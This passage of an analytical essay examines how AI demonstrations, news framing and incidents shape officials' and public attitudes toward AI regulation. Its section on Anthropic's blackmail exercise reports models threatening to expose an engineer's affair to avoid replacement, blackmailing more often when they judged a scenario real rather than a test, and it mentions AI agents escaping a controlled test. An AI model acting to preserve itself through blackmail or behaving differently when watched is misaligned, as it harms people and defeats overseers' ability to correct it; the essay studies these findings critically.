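His statement about weapons went well beyond what he had seen. The AI had manoeuvred against a single opponent that everyone on board knew was the target. Deciding whether to fire also means telling an enemy from an airliner and judging who else might die. A mock dogfight over a test range provides no evidence about civilian deaths, which mattered more than anything else to the war-college officers whom Lushenko surveyed. It also does not address the International Committee of the Red Cross's concern about leaving life-and-death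 decisions to sensors and software.

It is also unclear whether the flight changed Kendall's mind, because we don't know how he would have answered the weapons question the day before. He may have been trying to persuade other people. Copp writes that Kendall went to Edwards partly to make "a public statement of confidence". Riding in the jet made that statement more believable than a speech, since he would have been hurt if it had crashed. But he relied on the AI only to fly, with a human pilot as backup, so the ride is evidence of his trust in its flying and not in its judgement about weapons.

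Work on the X-62A continued after Kendall's flight. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an AI program had flown the jet through manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that in later tests, some flown that April, the jet used live infrared data to make 27 autonomous intercepts of an airborne target over eight flights. The next step is to add a modern radar and data link, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reports that the Air Force was also approaching a possible decision on the second stage of its combat drone programme. All of this might have happened without Kendall's flight, because the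 Air Force had asked for the money and planned the drones before he flew.

### What a run of successes can prove

A simple calculation shows how little a short run of successes reveals about a system's failure rate. Suppose that a system fails in a proportion p of trials and that one trial doesn't affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

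(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n trials without a failure and n is large, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, a perfect record would have less than a 5% chance.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
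| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 27 | 11% | 11% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If we count a takeover by the safety pilot as a failure, the twelve set-ups in Kendall's flight, all completed without one, are consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. If each of the three versions of the AI flew four set-ups, the rate for any one version could be as high as 53%. Both figures understate the possible failure rate in wider use, because the set-ups all took place on the same day against the same pilot and so covered a narrow range of conditions.

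Earlier flights add less evidence than they would if the software had stayed the same. The Washington Times reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so some of the earlier successes came from older versions. Test flights can still reveal faults that a simulator misses. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until you actually fly.

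Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They based this on the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

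Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. Over 275 million miles, cars exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in about three deaths on average, and would have only a 5% chance of none. That chance rises to 22% for cars twice as safe and 74% for cars ten times as safe. Once a death occurs, researchers have to estimate the death rate instead. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires nearly 100 deaths.

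By the same rule, Waymo's 50 million driverless miles without a death show only that its fatal crash rate is below about one per 17 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate. Less serious crashes are common enough to measure much sooner. At the human rate that Teoh and colleagues found, about 740,000 miles without a reportable crash would show that a fleet was no worse than human drivers. An official licensing a new robotaxi service can therefore reasonably demand good evidence about crashes, but would have to wait years for good evidence about deaths.

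An organiser can alarm people more easily than reassure them, because one failure is enough to prove that a system can fail. But a single failure, like a single success, does not show how often the system will fail.

### Deepfakes in Sacramento and viruses in Congress

In May 2025, staff of the California legislature watched the non-profit Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) show what criminals could do with publicly available AI tools. Its founders, the software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, used details from sources such as LinkedIn profiles to create fraudulent emails, compromising fake images and scandalous news stories about real people. They also showed how AI could produce false reports that polling stations had closed because of threats. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy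 and Common Cause California sponsored the event.

Josh Lowenthal, a member of the state assembly, let CivAI clone his voice and image. He called the results "strikingly accurate" and said the presentation was a wake-up call that showed regulation was falling far behind. But Lowenthal was a technology entrepreneur who sat on the assembly's privacy committee and had agreed to take part, so he may not have needed much persuading.

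An important strength of this kind of demonstration is that it closely resembles the harm. A criminal could use the same tools on the same public information, and an official who can't tell the fake Lowenthal from the real one learns that such a fake can be convincing. But the demonstration doesn't show her how many criminals do this, how often they succeed, or how many voters a false report would keep at home.

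CivAI's effect on legislation is harder to trace because it does not recommend particular policies. States were also already passing AI laws. California's governor had signed at least 17 AI bills the year before the Sacramento event, and Montana became the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes in the same month as the event. A legislator who voted for another such law might well have done so without seeing CivAI's demonstration.

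The best sign of an effect comes from Arizona. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for the state's top election official, showed CivAI's demonstration to election officials from all 15 counties. He says more people now tell him, "Oh wow, I really get it now". This is one presenter's impression, but it fits the training's purpose of helping officials understand a threat to their own work.

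On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI legislation, brought research groups from 14 universities to a congressional office building in Washington. Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented where drones were deployed, according to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025).

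The virus tool was further from causing harm than the faked voices, because a faked voice is ready to use on a victim, while somebody with a virus design would still have to make the virus, and the design might not work. The Center did not mention this difference in its announcement. Within two days of the event, before any effect on Congress could be known, the Center's director said he was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation.

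### The blackmail exercise

The best-known alarming demonstration took place entirely inside a simulation. In May 2025, Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on its new model, Claude Opus 4. Journalists focused on one test, in which the model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*). Anthropic later published the details in *Agentic misalignment*, which repeated the test with 16 models from several companies.

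In the main experiment, each model controlled a fictional company's email and was instructed to serve American interests. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had different goals. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times for each model. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 15%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. Claude Opus 4 behaved very differently when the scenario was changed.

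| Situation of Claude Opus 4 | Runs in which it blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| It faces replacement by a model with different goals | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| It faces replacement by a model with the same goals | 86% |
| No replacement and no conflict over goals | 0% |

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes an anonymous member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk real to people who had never thought about it. In its own report, Anthropic says it wanted to find risks before they appeared in real use. Both accounts could be true. The wish to persuade could explain why the scenario involves an affair and a deadline instead of a duller, more likely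 kind of misbehaviour, but it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

The Air Force controlled who could watch Kendall's flight, and officials did not say who had won an earlier dogfight between the AI and a human pilot. Anthropic, by contrast, published its prompts, its code and the result when the model faced no threat or conflict, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Much of this was missing from the headlines, which Fortune (2025) describes as blaring that the model "will scheme". Fortune also asks whether the backlash will discourage other companies from being as open. That is a danger if the public thinks worse of a company that reports a bad result than of one that never ran the test. Anthropic also tested its competitors' models, which let it show that the problem was not confined to its own.

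### The charge of contrivance

Critics can fairly call the blackmail scenario contrived. Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make its models misbehave more often, and it tried to remove every honest option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody senior was reachable and that his likely successors agreed with him. They also mentioned the affair and the replacement close together. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because it seems to be there for a reason. The 96% figure is therefore fairly precise for this scenario but almost no help in predicting how models would behave in an ordinary office.

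One reply to the suspicion that Anthropic simply got the behaviour it asked for is that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and that they did it even though they would normally refuse harmful requests. The Next Web (2026) answers the claim that the model was only playing an evil AI in a story by pointing out that it makes no difference to Kyle whether the letter came from a real wish to survive or an imitation of one. That is right about the harm, but it doesn't show how often a real inbox would resemble the one in the test.

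Models may also have behaved differently if they recognised the scenario as a test. In a further 500 runs, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to work out first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it labelled as real, compared with 6.5% of those it labelled as tests. Anthropic concludes that artificial tests may understate the danger, but also warns that a model's stated reasoning may not be what drives its behaviour. The instruction itself seems to have had a large effect too. The model blackmailed Kyle in between 16% and 30% of the 500 runs, depending on what it did in those it didn't label. This is far below the rates in the table for a model that faced replacement and had no rule against using personal affairs.

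*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a response to Anthropic's research, proposes measuring how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act on its own initiative. Researchers could then compare test scenarios with the instructions that real businesses write, to see how far a contrived prompt is from a normal one. Kendall's dogfight was also contrived, with a known opponent and no live weapons, though few people seem to have criticized it for that.

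Reassuring test results need as much scrutiny as alarming ones. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, after Anthropic wrote new training data to remove the behaviour. If Anthropic again used 100 runs, a score of zero is consistent with a true blackmail rate of up to 3%, even in this scenario. The scenario has also been public since 2025, so newer models may be more likely to recognise it and behave well because of that. A model that never blackmails anyone can still misbehave in other ways, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models showed.

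### Whom a demonstration can persuade

A demonstration can change somebody's mind only if it contradicts something she believes. An official who thinks AI can't fake a colleague's voice will learn a lot from CivAI. The blackmail exercise should surprise anyone who thought safety training had made such behaviour impossible. But another official may accept that AI could do these things and still think that no sensible company would give AI unrestricted access to its email, or that regulators would step in first. Her doubts are about people and institutions, so more examples of a model misbehaving shouldn't change her mind. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 were better evidence for her, because companies that knew the risks still failed to contain their agents.

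Technically knowledgeable viewers may object instead that the prompt made the program's behaviour predictable, so there is nothing to worry about. Some of them are right, but others find the result obvious only in hindsight. An organiser could tell them apart by asking everyone to write down a prediction before the demonstration. Anthropic's researchers had not expected prompts tuned on Claude to produce so much blackmail from other companies' models, so at least that result was not obvious in advance.

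Demonstrations still have some use despite both objections. Hatz and colleagues found that many officials feel they know too little about AI to make decisions about it. Without a demonstration, these officials would have to rely on whoever sounded most confident. But an organiser who wants to persuade a particular official should first find out what she doubts.

Published test results can also act as demonstrations, and they reach officials who never attend an event. One example is the set of cyber test results from April 2026 for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. A meeting or speech after their release would be weak evidence that the results had changed anyone's mind, since officials also respond to news coverage, lobbying and each other. An official who dropped their opposition to a measure and cited the results as the reason would be stronger evidence.

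No controlled study appears to have tested whether watching an AI demonstration changes what policymakers believe or do. The evidence consists of statements from organisers and from people who agreed to take part, with no comparison group. A controlled test would not be difficult to arrange. Moore, for instance, could have trained election officials in eight of Arizona's 15 counties, chosen at random, then sent a harmless fake message to officials in all 15 and compared how many in each group fell for it. Officials in the other seven counties could have had their training afterwards.

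## How warnings, stories and framing change attitudes

Few people will attend a demonstration like those staged for Congress or the Air Force. Most learn about the dangers of AI from news articles, films, campaigners and the people who build it. Researchers have tested how several kinds of message affect the public and, in one case, legislators.

### Why some risks frighten people more than the statistics suggest

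The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes two qualities that make a hazard more frightening than its death toll alone would suggest. One is dread, which people feel when a hazard seems uncontrollable, could kill many at once, or threatens people who never agreed to it. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greatest when a hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood. Driving your own car scores low on both, although it kills many people. Riding in a robotaxi is less familiar and gives the passenger no control, so a low crash rate may not reassure her. An AI system that escapes human control scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

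This theory explains why people are afraid, but it doesn't show that their fear is mistaken. The number of deaths a new technology has caused so far may be a poor guide to its risk, because the worst accident may not have happened yet.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why risks that experts consider minor can alarm the public and have large effects on society and the economy. Part of their answer is that people react to each other as well as to the hazard.

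People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a danger, the more easily examples come to mind and the more plausible the danger seems, which leads to more talk. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) call this cycle an availability cascade.

In an informational cascade, people with little information of their own rely on what others seem to believe. Suppose ten councillors say in turn whether they think a robotaxi service is dangerous, and each has independent evidence that is right 60% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third has reason to agree even if her own evidence points the other way, because theirs outweighs it two to one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so all ten give the same answer based on only two people's evidence.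 When the first two agree, the chance that both are wrong is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or about 31%, which is much higher than most people would expect when a council is unanimous.

In a reputational cascade, people say what they expect others to approve of. A councillor who privately thinks self-driving cars are safe may keep quiet after a crash because she doesn't want to sound callous.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They can be campaigners, journalists, officials or companies, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. For example, environmental groups remind people of Chernobyl, and corporations publicise enormous court awards to win support for changing the law. Such campaigns can draw attention to a neglected problem or spread a false alarm, so a belief that spreads this way may still be true.

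Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What* that people often guard against whichever danger comes to mind most easily. They can't guard against every risk, he argues, because precautions create risks of their own. Keeping robotaxis off the road, for instance, leaves more of the driving to people, who also crash.

### News articles about benefits and risks

Framing means emphasizing one aspect of a subject, such as its risks or benefits. In May 2024, researchers tested the framing of AI in a survey experiment with a sample matched to the US population. One group read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read a 405-word article about the harm AI could do in the same areas. A control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved answers on a 1-to-7 scale, compared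 with the control group.

| Opinion | Favourable article | Unfavourable article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

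The second and third rows are identical in the published results, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The unfavourable article had two to three times the effect of the favourable one. This resembles the laboratory finding that a machine's errors affect trust more than its successes do, but the unfavourable article may have been better written or more vivid. In Margalit and Raviv's experiment, however, favourable comments about AI moved opinion at least as much as unfavourable ones.

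Reading about risks reduced support for AI much more than it raised support for regulation. Many people probably wanted regulation already, which left less room for an increase.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. The people left in the two article groups may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group, which weakens that comparison. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids this problem, and their support for development differed by 0.91 points.

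That large difference depends on people reading a whole article. An earlier experiment used a single sentence with a picture. Support for developing AI was 58% with no message, 59% after a favourable sentence and 55% after one that mentioned the end of humanity.

### Science fiction and "killer robots"

Supporters of autonomous weapons often accuse campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a 2018 study, which they summarised for Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes. They also asked which popular science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample answered this question first, so they had the films in mind when they answered the questions about weapons. The other half answered it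 afterwards.

Neither the label nor the reminder of the films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially when the film questions came first. This link could be a selection effect, since people choose which films they watch. The effect of question order is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled the order, but it appeared only among those who watched the most.

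In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" made no difference to support for a ban campaign either. She concluded that campaigners were channelling an existing fear. She did think the name affected media coverage, so it may still help the campaign get noticed.

Presenting the weapons as necessary does raise support, as Horowitz pointed out in his reply to Carpenter on Duck of Minerva. The term "killer robot" probably has less effect because it adds little to the description of a machine that kills without human approval, whereas military need gives people a new reason to accept such a machine.

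Films may still have influenced public attitudes. Almost all American adults, including those in the control group, grew up with stories about murderous machines, so an experiment that changes a label for a few minutes can't measure the effect those stories had already had.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics object to warnings about human extinction because they think such warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses large risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and unconstructive. (An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or future.)

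*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this objection in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. The first group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, the second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

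The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised the rating for present harms, by 0.18 and 0.12, so fear of catastrophe did not displace other concerns on this measure. The 0.12 increase was not significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

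One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the drop narrowly missed significance after correction. The third experiment was larger and found a small, non-significant rise, so the drop was probably due to chance.

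In every group in the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Yet they expected both to have about equally large impacts if they happened, which is hard to explain if they took "existential" literally. They may have doubted the existential harms so much that they gave little thought to how bad those would be.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary that takes existential risk seriously, treats the study as refuting the distraction claim. Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

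Her caution is justified, because many critics worry mainly about where resources go. People can worry about two dangers as easily as one, but a legislative committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. To test whether warnings about extinction divert resources from other AI harms, researchers would need to study committee agendas, research grants and newsroom budgets.

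### Which warnings lead people to act

People who want more safeguards disagree about whether to warn the public about extinction or about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for warning about nearer harms, even when the goal is to win rules against catastrophic ones. They say extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

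An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, messages about inequality and mental health were weaker, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

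The poor result for mental health came largely from one message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's score was average. When only three messages represent a theme, its rank can depend heavily on their wording, so the existential theme might also have done better with different sentences.

The test also ranks messages only against each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them moved people. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they measured which message people chose on a screen. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

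The theory behind the advice is also hard to reconcile with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that Trippenbach and colleagues say changed opinion and policy. They explain that the danger was not remote from experience because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That addresses the theory's claim about personal experience, but if people also avoid reminders of death, they should have avoided this film.

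Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on campaigns, so they have a professional interest in finding effective messages. Their conclusion was unwelcome to many of their likely readers. They acknowledge that people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI catastrophes, took action because of warnings of mortal danger, but suggest that such people are unusual.

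Average scores may understate the effect of a warning. One that doesn't affect most people but leads a few hundred engineers to change careers could matter more than one that mildly worries millions. For a mass campaign, though, the survey results support using warnings about jobs and children. The survey predates the AI agent break-ins of 2026, which gave people a real example of AI systems escaping control.

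### Stories and expertise in state legislatures

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to run an experiment on US state legislators. They emailed each of the roughly 7,300 legislators one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar they held that December.

Some of the emails told a story. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Other emails gave neutral facts and included a fact sheet. Some emails stressed economic and geopolitical consequences, and others stressed social and ethical ones. The control email gave only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

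The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if she clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control email, and expert information raised it about as much. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 100 in every 1,000 legislators had engaged with the control email, about 130 would have engaged with a story.

Schiff and Schiff had not expected stories to do so well, because governments often say they need more expertise on AI. But the story and expert-information emails both discussed AI, while the control email said little or nothing about it, so the 30% difference may reflect recipients' interest in AI more than the effect of stories. The better evidence for stories is that they did no worse than expert information.

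Legislators engaged with ethical messages as much as with economic ones, regardless of party. They responded much more if their legislature had more staff and longer sessions, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. The second result suggests that campaigners may do best where the subject is new.

Clicks measure engagement, which is different from trust. A legislator might click on the story about Williams because it alarms her, because she doubts it, or because she wants to defend the police. Her click doesn't show whether she would let the police use facial recognition, and the experiment did not track how legislators voted. A story about a wrongful arrest and a fact sheet on the benefits of AI could get the same number of clicks and have opposite effects on trust.

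The lack of a party difference may not last either. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines case studies with a survey of state legislators to examine how AI policy, which at first appeared bipartisan, becomes partisan. Once an issue divides the parties, legislators may judge a story about it by who tells it.

### The argument over slowing down in 2026

By September 2026, some of the strongest warnings were coming from the AI industry. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Jacob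 Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had resigned that month, warned more starkly that AI could kill all humans. On 23 September, according to the Associated Press, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council.

President Trump, by contrast, rejected guardrails for AI and wrote that the only one it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, Axios reported. Later that month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

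A common argument against slowing down AI development is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. This argument has some effect on opinion. Americans became more willing to develop AI weapons when Gallup asked them to imagine another country doing so, and competition with China was one of the stories that engaged state legislators. Like Amodei's warning, the argument works by asking people to picture a disaster, in this case one caused by going too slowly rather than too fast.

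The framing experiments are a poor guide to how this argument will affect the public, because each participant read only one side. Americans in September heard both sides, from speakers many of them already liked or disliked. Quinnipiac's figures for expected harm from AI in daily life barely changed between March and September. The two messages may have cancelled out, or most people may have paid little attention to either.

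### Whether companies warn for their own benefit

Critics have long suspected the AI industry's motives for warning about extinction. An article in The Wire Science discusses why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about it. One reason it gives is that talking about a hypothetical threat is easier for them than dealing with the harm their products already do. A warning can also work as advertising, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. And strict rules could be easier for a large company to follow than for a small competitor.

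The charge is plausible, but a company can profit from a warning that is true. Kuran and Sunstein note that corporations that publicise large court awards may have justified concerns, even though those concerns serve their interests. The threat is also less hypothetical than it was. The Wire Science wrote that there was no obvious path from the AI models of its time to a system that could evade every attempt at containment. The break-ins of 2026 fell far short of that, but AI agents did escape from a controlled test.

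A better test of sincerity is whether the speaker gives anything up, and by that test the companies' record is mixed. In February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor. But OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model after it failed internal safety tests, Reuters reported, and the delay probably cost the company money. Coxon's warning is harder to explain by self-interest, since NDTV reported that he left Anthropic before his shares vested.

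The advertising theory also fits badly with the experiment on news articles, in which reading about AI's risks made people less supportive of developing AI and more supportive of regulating it. A company that wanted public approval would do better to talk about AI's uses in medicine. But investors and defence ministries may react differently, and if they are the intended audience, a frightening product could still be good for business.

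## When public fear leads to regulation and when it does not

Frightening news can change poll results within days. Officials may respond within a week, after several years, or not at all. Political scientists have long tried to explain why these responses differ, mostly by studying older subjects such as transport and oil spills.

### From event to rule

The standard account is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon argued that three things happen more or less separately: people come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and political circumstances change, for instance through an election. A policy window is a short period in which advocates can bring the three together. Advocates who start drafting only after a disaster often miss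 the window.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and rare, and which the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Birkland found that these events matter more when organised groups are ready to use them. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, but much of the work had been done before the spill, during more than a decade of argument in Congress over oil-spill law.

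Both books are mainly about national government, which can write new law on almost anything. City councils have narrower powers, so regulation of autonomous systems also depends on who has the legal power to act. A rule therefore needs attention, a ready proposal, an authority able to act and a political opening.

This kind of theory is easy to apply in hindsight, because whenever a rule follows an event, someone can say the policy window must have been open. Legal powers and draft proposals are more useful for prediction, since anyone can check them before the event.

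| Case | Who had the power to act | Time to official response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, Arizona, 2018 | Governor | 8 days | Suspension of one company's tests |
| Cruise crash, California, 2023 | State agencies | 22 days | Suspension of one company's driverless permits |
| Waymo blackout, San Francisco, 2025 | Mainly state agencies | 72 days, to a city hearing | Promises from the company |
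| Exam grades, England, 2020 | Ministers and the exam regulator | 4 days | Withdrawal of the algorithm |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Government and parliament | Years | Government's resignation, compensation and later oversight of algorithms |

### Uber in Arizona and Cruise in California

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed self-driving cars. In March 2018, he updated an earlier executive order to allow cars on public roads with nobody behind the wheel, according to Fortune (2018). On 26 March, eight days after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, he told the state's transport department to suspend Uber's testing. The Express Tribune reports that he called the police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming".

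Ducey had opened Arizona's roads to autonomous vehicles by executive order, so he could suspend Uber's testing with a letter and needed no vote in the legislature. He also gave up little by doing so, because Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, as Transport Topics' *Arizona Suspends Uber's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* points out. His order allowing driverless cars stayed in force, and Waymo later ran a driverless taxi service in Phoenix. AZPM's *Gov. Ducey Suspends Uber From Autonomous Testing* calls the suspension a major step back from his embrace of the technology, which is fair only as a description of his tone. Ducey presented the death as Uber's failure to meet Arizona's expectations, so he could respond to public alarm without asking whether Arizona's rules were too loose.

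California already had a permit system, under which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a permit immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV used this power against Cruise on 24 October 2023, 22 days after one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Two of its grounds were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had "misrepresented" safety information, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. KQED reports that the DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose the full details of the collision. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in 2024 it admitted in a federal criminal case that it had filed a false report about the crash, according to the US Justice Department.

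The DMV can't watch every car, so it relies on companies' own accounts of their crashes to judge whether the rest of a fleet is safe. A company that hides part of one crash makes all its other reports less believable. But because the DMV cited both safety and a lack of candour in Cruise's case, nobody can tell whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been honest.

San Francisco, where the crash happened, had no power to suspend Cruise. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) explains that the DMV shares jurisdiction with another state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before robotaxi services expanded, and after the suspension it again asked the commission to reverse what it called an unlimited expansion. The city therefore already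 had a proposal for a general rule when public attention peaked, but the DMV's action applied only to Cruise.

### The Waymo blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA (2026), the city's transport planning authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

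A committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologised and said that a surge in requests for remote help had slowed its responses. It described changes to its software and extra training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline. But it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it has per car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. The supervisors asked Waymo to help city agencies develop emergency protocols, using a federal grant.

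A company that withheld such figures from the DMV would have to worry about its permits. Waymo had less to fear from the supervisors, who could embarrass it but did not license it. That probably explains some of the difference between the Cruise and Waymo cases. Cruise's car also badly injured a woman, while SFCTA reports no deaths or injuries from the blackout. And San Francisco's voters liked self-driving cars much more in 2026 than in 2023, so a politician had less to gain from attacking them.

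### Exam grades and childcare benefits

In 2020, the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' proposed grades, partly according to each school's past results. On 13 August, pupils learned that the algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of the proposed A-level grades, which universities use to award places. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual withdrew the algorithm and restored the teachers' grades.

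Hundreds of thousands of families learned their children's grades on the same morning, and many could name the university place that their child had lost. The teachers' grades were already on file, and Scotland's government had switched to them a few days earlier. Ministers could do the same without new legislation. The switch solved the immediate problem so completely that little pressure remained for a general law on government algorithms, and Parliament did not pass one in response.

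The Dutch scandal did far more damage and took much longer to bring down a government. Over several years, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay sums that ruined them. A risk-scoring program, which treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, helped choose which claims officials examined. Each family received its own letter and fought its own case, so the country never saw the harm all at once. Journalists and a few members of parliament slowly connected the cases. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, shortly before an election.

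The Netherlands later created a public register of government algorithms and gave its data-protection authority a role in supervising them. But officials and an extremely strict repayment law caused much of the harm, so better rules for algorithms would have prevented only part of it.

### How often incidents change the law

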